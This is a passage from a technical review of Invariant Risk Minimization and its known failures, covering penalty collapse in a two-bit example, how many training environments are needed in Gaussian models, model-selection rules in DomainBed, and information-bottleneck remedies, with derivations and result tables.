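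Kamath and colleagues separated the two questions by rerunning the experiment 100 times, with random settings from the same ranges and new splits of the training data, and looking at the whole spread of results. They measured loss as half the squared error, with labels of $-1$ and $1$. The expected test loss is then 0.375 for the best invariant predictor, 0.5 for the null predictor, and 0.985 for an ideal ERM predictor trained on unlimited data.

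IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM across these runs but did not quite match the best invariant predictor. Its advantage therefore did not depend on selecting one lucky network. The ranges came from the original experiment, so this is not a fully independent test. Kamath and colleagues then used only the training environments to select the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective at a fixed $\lambda$ of 1,000,000. Its test loss was notably worse than that of the null predictor, which predicts zero for every image.

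That result comes from one selection rule applied to one set of runs, and another rule might have given a better result. But Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. They also found that on an altered Colored MNIST with less label noise, IRMv1 loses its advantage even before anyone selects a network.

### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. Every such choice rests on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The two researchers built DomainBed, a collection of image datasets and training methods, and compared the methods under three rules for choosing settings.

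Training-domain validation, the usual procedure, holds back part of each training environment, pools these parts and selects the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data, so it doesn't suit Invariant Risk Minimisation well, which is designed for cases where they differ.

For each candidate setting, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training environment in turn, trains a model on the others and tests it on the one held out. It selects the setting with the best average accuracy and uses it to train a final model on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from a common population. The method wouldn't help on the original Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments. Each model would train on just one, so IRM would have no second environment to compare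 it with, and relying on colour would also improve accuracy in the environment held out.

Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmarking method, and they limit it to 20 queries per method, one for each random setting. They also evaluate only the final state of each network, so nobody can use the test data to decide when to stop training. The result can still be too optimistic, because selection uses test data, or too pessimistic, because 20 settings are few. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and not to compare them with baselines tuned without the test data.

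The table gives their percentage accuracies for ERM and IRM under each rule. Its Colored MNIST figures are not comparable with those from 2019 because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the results.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
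| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM perform about equally under training-domain validation. Selecting models with access to the test environment raises ERM's accuracy by 6.5 points and IRM's by 18.4. This access alone doesn't explain IRM's success, since ERM had the same 20 queries to the test environment and finished almost 12 points behind. But IRM needs that access to show its advantage. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, it leads by only 2 points, and both methods are well below 50% accuracy.

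Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also discuss a suggestion from the REx paper to choose the settings on a different dataset whose environments are all available. This keeps the test data out of tuning, but it works only if the two datasets are sufficiently alike. That may be hard to arrange for IRM, because a suitable $\lambda$ depends strongly on how the environments differ.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their image comparison and found no clear overall advantage for IRM. IRM leads narrowly under test-domain validation, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets it averages about 69.0%, against 70.7% for ERM. Under training-domain validation IRM trails by one point, mostly because of DomainNet, where it reaches 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. The six datasets besides Colored MNIST are a weak test of IRM's purpose, however. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that the environments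 in these datasets change how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not the relation between image and label. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, even a perfect version of IRM would have little to gain over ERM.

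## Two binary features where the penalty is zero without invariance

The heavy label noise in Colored MNIST keeps the scalar penalty from failing. Kamath and colleagues found that with less noise, the penalty can be zero for a predictor that still relies on colour, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Their example has only two binary inputs, so you can check it by hand.

The label $Y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $\alpha$, and $X_2$ is a copy with its sign flipped with probability $\beta_e$. Only $\beta_e$ changes between environments, so $X_2$ is the spurious feature. $X_1$ stands for the digit's class and $X_2$ for its colour. The loss is half the squared error.

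The example separates two problems that the literature often treats as one. Full IRM allows the classifier on top of the representation to be any function. Scalar IRM picks the predictor with the lowest total risk among those whose scalar penalty is exactly zero in every training environment, and IRMv1 turns into it as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. For this loss, the penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$$

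in each environment, that is, when the mean square of the predictions equals their mean product with the label.

Kamath and colleagues solve full IRM by going through every way of grouping the four possible inputs and checking whether the expected label in each group stays the same across environments. Only two predictors survive. One is the null predictor and the other is $(1 - 2\alpha)X_1$, which ignores colour. (A representation that records only whether the two bits agree is also invariant, but it carries no information about the label, so the best prediction from it is zero.)

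The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$ and training values of 0.1 and 0.2 for $\beta_e$. Scalar IRM then gives $0.5X_1$, the same predictor as full IRM. ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits are 1 and $-0.31$ when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, so the sign of its prediction follows the colour.

### The failure with a more reliable digit

Now let $X_1$ be wrong 10% of the time, and let $X_2$ be wrong 20% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second. $X_1$ is now the more accurate feature in both, which should make the problem easier. The table gives each method's prediction when $X_1 = 1$ (the predictions for $X_1 = -1$ follow by symmetry) and its loss in the two training environments and in a test environment where $X_2$ is wrong 90% of the time.

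| Predictor | $X_2 = 1$ | $X_2 = -1$ | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scalar IRM depends on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is more than twice that of full IRM. (The paper's figure of 0.28 for ERM looks like a slip, since the ERM predictor in the table works out at 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

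The scalar penalty is nonetheless zero. In the first training environment the bits agree 74% of the time, so the mean square of the predictions is

$$0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 = 0.698.$$

For the mean product with $Y$, count the cases where the prediction has the right sign and subtract those where it has the wrong one. When the bits agree, these are 72% and 2% of all cases. When they differ, they are 18% and 8%. This gives

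$$0.70 \times 0.9557 + 0.10 \times 0.2943 = 0.698.$$

Both quantities are 0.665 in the second environment. They are also equal in the test environment, at 0.235, so the penalty would be zero even there.

Comparing the predictions with the true expected labels shows what has gone wrong:

| Inputs | Scalar IRM's prediction | Expected label, first environment | Expected label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
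| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The expected labels differ between environments, so the predictor isn't invariant. Its predictions are overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they differ. Multiplying all the predictions by one number reduces one error but increases the other. At a multiplier of 1, these two effects cancel exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero. This is an example of penalty collapse, in which the scalar penalty falls to about zero although the predictor is useless or still uses spurious features.

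$X_1$ determines the sign of the prediction under ERM, full IRM and scalar IRM, so all three would classify 90% of the test cases correctly. Their predictions differ only in confidence, so a benchmark that reports accuracy alone would not reveal the failure in this idealised example.

### Where the extra solutions come from

Kamath and colleagues first found these numbers by solving the equations on a computer. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them a short derivation. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ be the correlations of the two bits with the label. The penalty is zero in environment $e$ if

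$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the two predictors that full IRM also accepts. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and substituting this back gives

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

The square root is real and non-zero only if $a^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so $X_1$ must be wrong less than 14.64% of the time (or more than 85.36%, where it is equally informative with its sign flipped). The 25% noise in Colored MNIST is well outside this range. With 10% noise, $a = 0.8$, and the extra solutions are $0.625X_1 \pm 0.331X_2$. Scalar IRM gives the solution with the plus sign in the table.

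Logistic loss behaves similarly, with a lower threshold of about 7.7%. Kamath and colleagues give an example where the digit is wrong 5% of the time and the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Full IRM gives the class indicated by the digit a probability of 0.95 whatever the colour. Scalar IRM gives it 0.99 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.71 when it doesn't.

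This is consistent with the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues that a single scalar is enough for linear predictors. If $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ is the only feature, the best linear classifier on it multiplies it by 1 in every environment, as the theorem requires, but the best unrestricted classifier differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor full IRM accepts also passes the scalar test, so the scalar version can only add solutions.

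### More environments and larger penalty weights

Adding more environments with the same $\alpha$ does not remove the extra solutions. For a fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty has the form $F + \beta_e G$, where $F$ and $G$ depend on the predictor but not on the environment. If this is zero for two different values of $\beta_e$, then $F$ and $G$ must both be zero, so the derivative is zero for every other value too.

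The average of $\beta_e$ over the training environments determines which of the solutions has the lowest risk. The loss of $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ is about $0.085 + 0.33\beta_e$, while that of $0.8X_1$ is 0.18 in every environment. When the average is below about 0.29, scalar IRM chooses the first predictor, which gives colour a positive weight. Above about 0.71, it chooses the mirror image, which gives colour a negative weight. It ignores colour only between these two values, but a training set in that range also makes colour less useful to ERM. At an average of exactly 0.5, the pooled data contain no relation between colour and label, so ERM finds $0.8X_1$ without any penalty.

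Raising $\lambda$ makes the solution worse. Kamath and colleagues computed the IRMv1 solution at increasing penalty weights, listing all stationary points of the objective because ordinary optimisers sometimes stopped at a local minimum. The solution moves smoothly from ERM to scalar IRM, and the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.25 to 0.33. In the regression example, raising $\lambda$ to as much as a million moved the solution towards the causal predictor. In the binary example, no value of $\lambda$ can make $0.8X_1$ the preferred solution, because the scalar IRM predictor also has a penalty of zero and its total risk is lower (0.32 against 0.36).

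A small penalty is also weak evidence of invariance. The derivatives for ERM are about 0.0013 and $-0.0013$, so its total penalty is 0.0000035, and $\lambda$ must exceed roughly 1,900 before ERM does worse than scalar IRM on the objective. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* argues more generally that a model can keep the squared derivative below a small threshold and still use spurious features. In this example, ERM would meet almost any such threshold.

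### Diagnosis and proposed repairs

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces the failure to IRM's indirect comparison of environments. With squared loss, full IRM requires that $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X) = h] = h$ for every prediction $h$ and every environment $e$. Because the right-hand side is the same in every environment, the left-hand sides must also agree. Scalar IRM replaces this with $\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = \mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$, where both sides depend on the environment. Both sides were 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other, and the condition does not require these two values to match.

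Huh and Baidya extend the argument to classifiers built from any restricted set of functions, and conclude that "no meaningful form of invariance can be stated for IRM" under such a restriction. This conclusion is too strong, because in the two-bit example a second test exposes the bad predictor. The test checks whether adding a small multiple of the cubed predictions would lower the risk. The derivative for that change is about 0.006 in the first environment and 0.015 in the second, rather than zero. A network whose output varies continuously would probably need many such tests, but the loss of invariance is a matter of degree.

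Their own proposal reverses the condition, requiring the average prediction given the label to be the same in every environment. Its simple form requires $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ to be equal across environments, which immediately forces $w_2 = 0$ in the two-bit model. It also gave lower test losses than IRMv1 on their artificial image tasks. However, it assumes that the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, which would not hold for a set of hospitals with different rates of disease.

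A second repair keeps the scalar penalty and adds the variance penalty from REx. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in the two-bit model, both penalties are zero for exactly the invariant predictors of full IRM. In the table of losses, the variance penalty rules out the scalar IRM predictor because its risk differs between the two training environments, while the predictor that uses only the digit has a risk of 0.18 in both. But this repair works only because the label noise $\alpha$ is the same in every environment. When label noise varies, the REx penalty counts against even the right predictor.

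IRM's inventors have helped explain why the scalar version fails more than they have defended it, as Bottou did with his derivation. Their 2019 guarantee assumed additive noise, which does not cover bits with flipped signs. Lopez-Paz attributes IRM's limited success to labels carrying too little information to identify an invariant mechanism, and to the bi-level problem being so hard that researchers had to approximate it. The two-bit example supports only the second reason, since full IRM finds the right predictor there from the same labels and just two environments.

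### The same failure in neural networks

To test whether the failure occurs in practice, Kamath and colleagues built a Colored MNIST with the same error rates and again trained networks 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. When the researchers selected the network with the lowest training objective, both methods did about as badly as the null predictor.

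So the networks lose IRMv1's advantage on the original dataset but do not show the full reversal. The theory assumes perfect digit recognition, unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the global minimum, and real training provides none of these. The network also receives the digit and the colour in the same pixels. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried a second design, closer to two separate bits, with one branch for the greyscale image and another for the colour. IRMv1's failure became more apparent, most clearly when they also made colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

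Chen and colleagues later measured test-environment accuracy on this failing version in ten trials. ERM reached 73.3%, IRMv1 76.8% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the REx variance penalty alone 82.9%. Adding the scalar penalty to the variance penalty with fixed weights gave 81.6%, and a method that adjusts both weights during training gave 83.7%. The scalar penalty contributed little beyond the variance penalty, even in the combination that repairs the theory. In the two-bit model, an ideal ERM predictor would follow the digit and be right 90% of the time, so the real ERM networks rely on colour much more than the model predicts.

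### When the invariant predictor is the wrong one

Full IRM avoids the extra solutions, but it can still select a poor predictor if several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues show this with two inputs that take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. $X_1$ takes each value with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in every environment. $X_2$ is 0 with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and is otherwise $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. In every environment the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone, and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone.

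Both $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are therefore invariant. The label's relation to the two inputs together does change, so no invariant predictor can use both. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this with a program that checked all 511 non-empty subsets of the nine possible inputs.

$X_2$ resembles a medical test that sometimes returns no result. The meaning of a result never changes, but the frequency of results does. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47, while that of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, $X_2$ gives a result more often than $X_1$ and has the lower loss, so IRM selects it. In the worst environments, however, $X_2$ is nearly always 0, and its loss approaches 0.5, no better than that of the null predictor.

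The differences are small and the example is artificial, but it shows that the best invariant predictor in training need not be the best in the worst case. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution everywhere would avoid the error, but it would also rule out every predictor whenever the label is more common in one environment than in another.

A predictor can also be invariant across all the training environments but not beyond them. In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 while $\beta_e$ rises from 0 to 0.3, and then $\beta_e$ stays fixed while $\alpha$ changes. Even with infinitely many training environments from the first stretch, $0.8X_1$ would look invariant, although it stops being so once $\alpha$ changes. They can rule this out only by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameter,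 meaning so smooth that their behaviour on any small stretch determines the rest. If the inputs and labels also take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify the predictors that are invariant everywhere. For scalar IRM, their general proof requires a continuum of training environments.

### Small sampling errors

Everything in the two-bit analysis so far assumes that the error rates are known exactly. In a finite sample they are slightly off, and an exact constraint may then have no useful solution. To illustrate this, Kamath and colleagues return to the favourable case, in which $X_1$ is wrong 25% of the time, and use three training environments:

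| Environment | $X_1$ wrong, exact | $X_1$ wrong, perturbed | $X_2$ wrong, exact | $X_2$ wrong, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.3 | 0.302 |

With the exact rates, scalar IRM finds $0.5X_1$. With the perturbed rates, only the null predictor has zero penalty in all three environments. The perturbations are realistic, since an error of 0.005 for $X_1$ is about one standard error in a sample of 7,500. Each environment adds an equation, and two weights can usually satisfy two slightly altered equations but not three. So if the penalty must be exactly zero, adding a third environment can replace a nearly correct predictor with the null predictor.

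Full IRM is even more fragile, since sampling noise will almost always make the expected labels differ slightly and may leave it with no solution. IRMv1 at a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates the errors. Its solutions for the exact and perturbed rates are similar at first, but as $\lambda$ grows, the solution for the perturbed rates jumps to the null predictor. So $\lambda$ should increase only as the sample grows, at a rate unknown in advance. Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing full IRM instead, by accepting a classifier whose risk is within a small margin of the best in each environment, but they leave open how to train a model that way.

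## Gaussian features and the number of environments needed

In the two-bit example, full IRM found the right predictor from two environments, and only its scalar version failed. With more spurious features, full IRM can fail too. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple classification model, full IRM needs more training environments than there are spurious features.

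### The model

The label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, nature draws two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features in $z_e$ are spurious, and their mean and variance depend on the environment. The learner receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ scrambles the features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error.

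If a feature has mean $m$ for one class, $-m$ for the other and variance $s^2$ in both, the log-odds of the label rise by $2m/s^2$ for each unit of the feature. This slope is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies for a single environmental feature, so IRM should reject that feature. However, a combination of several environmental features may have the same slope in every training environment, and IRM may use it.

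### The linear result

Let $f$ and the representation be linear, and let $E$ be the number of training environments. If $E > d_e$ and the environments differ enough, no representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier uses the environmental features. The solution is then the best predictor that uses $z_c$ alone. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower risk than that predictor. Since IRM minimises risk subject to its constraint, its solution then relies on environmental features.

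To prove the second part, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a vector $p$ of length 1 with

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is one fixed number. The combination $p \cdot z_e$ then has slope $2\tilde\mu$ in all of them. Each environment contributes one equation and $p$ has $d_e$ entries, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than environmental features.

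This example has one invariant feature with mean 1 and two environmental features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. All variances equal 1, and both classes are equally common. The environmental means are $(2, 0)$ in the first training environment and $(0, 2)$ in the second. In both environments, the sum $z_1 + z_2$ has mean $2y$ and variance 2, so its slope is 2. The last column of the table gives accuracy in a test environment with means $(-2, 0)$.

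| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| $z_c$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ | 95.8% | 28.2% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM selects the last. ERM selects it too, because the log-odds in the pooled data are exactly $2(z_c + z_1 + z_2)$. REx's variance penalty fixed the two-bit example but doesn't help here, because each predictor has the same risk in both training environments.

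A third training environment with means $(2, 2)$ solves the problem. The slope of $z_1 + z_2$ is 4 there, and no other combination of the two features works in all three environments, so only $z_c$ is left. A third environment with means $(1, 1)$ would not help, because it lies halfway between the first two. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no environment's mean be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights.

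The theorem also has a condition on the variances, which can never hold with exactly $d_e + 1$ environments. This matters when the variances differ. Suppose a single environmental feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The score $2.41z_c + z_e$ then has slope 1 in both environments and reaches accuracies of 90% and 93%, again beating the 84% of $z_c$. So the safe number of environments is $d_e + 2$, one more than the theorem's main statement suggests.

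### How badly IRM can do below the threshold

A small dependence on environmental features might be harmless. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it can be total. Below the threshold, the predictor that uses only $p \cdot z_e$ satisfies IRM's constraint, and it makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \|\mu_c\| / \sigma_c,$$

provided the classes are not too unbalanced. In the small example, this reads $1.41 > 1$. The condition can fail. If the invariant feature had mean 2 instead of 1, it would be right 97.7% of the time and would beat the environmental predictor.

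In simulations with unit variances, the left-hand side was close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$, so having fewer environments allows a stronger environmental predictor. That predictor's advantage disappeared only at about $d_e - d_c$ environments, which would be around 45 with 50 environmental and 5 invariant features.

They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier using only the invariant features could reach 71.9% accuracy, while one using the environmental features could reach nearly 100% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM generally performed like ERM and failed when they reversed the means of the environmental features. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor, though training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate.

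### The earlier guarantee for regression

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a positive theorem, for regression. In their setting the label is a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent noise. The inputs are a linear scrambling of those variables and others, which may correlate with the noise in any way. Take a representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ inputs. If it elicits an invariant predictor across more than

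$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in linear general position, the predictor is invariant in all environments.

Linear general position requires the training environments to be diverse. Each environment has a vector $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]v - \mathbb{E}[X\varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the label, and for every non-zero $v$ these vectors must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset have the same vector, so they count as one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments violate this condition only in exceptional cases, much as randomly chosen lines are rarely parallel.

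With 15 inputs, the theorem requires more than 29 environments at rank 1 and more than 13 at rank 5. A higher rank lowers this number, but Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't connect the rank to the objective that IRM minimises. The number also grows with the number of inputs, even if only a few hidden features change. The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments but doesn't show what happens with fewer, a case the Gaussian model covers.

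Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In their regressions, IRMv1 did well with 20 inputs and only three environments. They suspect that in many problems the expected labels cannot match even across two environments unless the representation captures the invariant features. The Gaussian model shows that this isn't true in general, though it gives little evidence of how often real data behave that way.

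### A predictor that switches outside the training data

Counting equations works only for linear representations. For nonlinear representations and any number of environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. The construction relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, a draw from a Gaussian with unit variances nearly always lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean.

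For each training environment, the construction uses two balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, centred at $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, with $\epsilon$ somewhat larger than 1. The classifier on top of the representation uses ERM's weights throughout. Inside the balls, the representation outputs $z_c$ and replaces the environmental features with zeros, so the whole predictor equals the best invariant one. Outside, the representation outputs both groups of features, so the predictor equals ERM.

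The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big).$$

For 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, even though this theorem's version covers every weight of the classifier and is stricter than the scalar one. ERM's rule usually has lower risk on those few inputs, so the modified predictor reduces risk in proportion to their share but adds a penalty in proportion to the square of that share. At any fixed $\lambda$, it can therefore have a lower IRM objective than the invariant predictor once the share is small enough.

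The result for test data needs a distance assumption. With unit variances, the new environment's mean must lie at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, where $\delta > 0$. The predictor then equals ERM on all but a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the test inputs. With 100 features, $\epsilon = 2$, $\delta = 3$ and five training environments, the required distance is 44 and $q$ is about 0.02%.

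This assumption is stricter than necessary, because a moderate shift can be enough. If the new mean is only 20 away from a training mean, a typical test point is about $\sqrt{20^2 + 100} \approx 22$ away from that training mean, well outside the ball's radius of 14.

If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label, the error rate can exceed $97.5\% - q$. This also requires the reversed features to be strong relative to the invariant ones, and ERM's weights to point in a useful direction in every training environment.

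The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A training set of 100,000 examples would probably contain no input outside the balls, so any objective computed from it would have the same value for both predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore extend the result to REx and similar methods. The result is a serious objection to any claim that a small penalty guarantees good behaviour far from the training data, but IRM's rivals share this weakness. The objection also matters less in low dimensions, because with ten environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, the bound allows up to 29% of the training inputs to fall outside the balls.

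### How much data ERM and IRM need

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods with limited data. Its version of IRM minimises the average loss among predictors whose estimated penalty is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$.

Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same solution at a similar rate. Suppose that the candidate predictors form a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ containing the true function, and that every environment covers the whole input space. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough for ERM to have

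$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ bounds the loss. For IRM the 2 becomes a 4, as long as $\mathcal{H}$ is large. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that adds about 4% to the number of examples. These are upper bounds, so they cannot show which method does better on a given dataset.

When some features are effects of the label (anti-causal features), or a hidden variable influences both the label and an input (confounding), ERM uses the spurious features however much data it has. But Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, IRM's weights come within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant ones if the sample grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$. By this bound, halving the distance takes about 16 times as much data.

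The guarantee depends on diverse environments. Its diversity assumption implies linear general position at rank 1, so 50 columns would need at least 100 environments. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the hidden causes, the number of environments must grow like the number of columns to the power $p$. The theorem also excludes the null predictor by assumption. (An earlier version of the linear proof contained an error, which the paper reports as fixed without any change to its main findings.)

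Their experiments used four variants of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift variant, the digit determines the label without noise, and the correlation between colour and label comes from selecting which digit-colour pairs to keep. ERM and IRM performed about equally on this variant, but IRM did much better on the original anti-causal dataset. In the confounded variant, the colour indicates whether the experimenters had flipped the label. IRM's test error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, but guessing would give 50%, so IRM's improvement had little practical value.

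### When the invariant features determine the label

In the covariate-shift variant, colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such invariant features fully informative and argue that most human-labelled image datasets have them. In classification tasks with such features, IRM's constraint may be unable to remove the spurious features at all.

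In their two-feature example, $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is 0 or 1 and equals the label, while $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is a copy that is wrong at a rate that varies between environments. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

$$w_{\mathrm{inv}}x_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}}x_{\mathrm{spu}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}}).$$

A linear rule with weight $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ on the invariant feature and $w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ on the spurious feature $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ makes no training errors whenever $w_{\mathrm{inv}} > |w_{\mathrm{spu}}|$. If the loss counts errors, every such rule is optimal in every environment, so even infinitely many training environments would not rule out the ones that use $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$. Using $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ does no harm while it stays at 0 or 1. But if $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is 5 in a new environment, the rule with $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\mathrm{spu}}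 = 0.5$ predicts 1 for every example with that value.

When the two classes are cleanly separated, no algorithm can guarantee good performance if the invariant features may take values outside their training range. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify points in the gap between the classes differently. Linear regression does not have this problem, because a slope fitted exactly in one range also holds in another.

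The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. In the example, $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ alone carries $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, while both features together carry 1.02 nats if the copy is right 90% of the time. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ to the IRMv1 objective for each environment, where $\gamma$ is a weight and $\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ is the variance of the predictor's output.

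Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a bottleneck version of ERM. In theory, it succeeds when the invariant features are fully informative and fails when they are only partially informative, while IRM does the reverse. The combined objective succeeds in both cases, although the partially informative case requires enough environments. The table shows test results on small linear problems with three training environments. An oracle trains on data in which shuffling has removed the spurious correlations.

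| Problem | ERM | IRM | ERM + bottleneck | IRM + bottleneck | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partially informative (squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Classification, fully informative (error rate) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification, partially informative (error rate) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the bottleneck does very well, and IRM contributes nothing. In the third, the combined method should work in theory, but with three environments every method performs close to chance. The bottleneck also has a smaller advantage in speed. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on ERM eventually drops the spurious feature, but extremely slowly. By the time the bottleneck version has reduced the feature's relative weight to 0.001, ERM's is still at least 0.09.

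### Fewer environments through stronger assumptions

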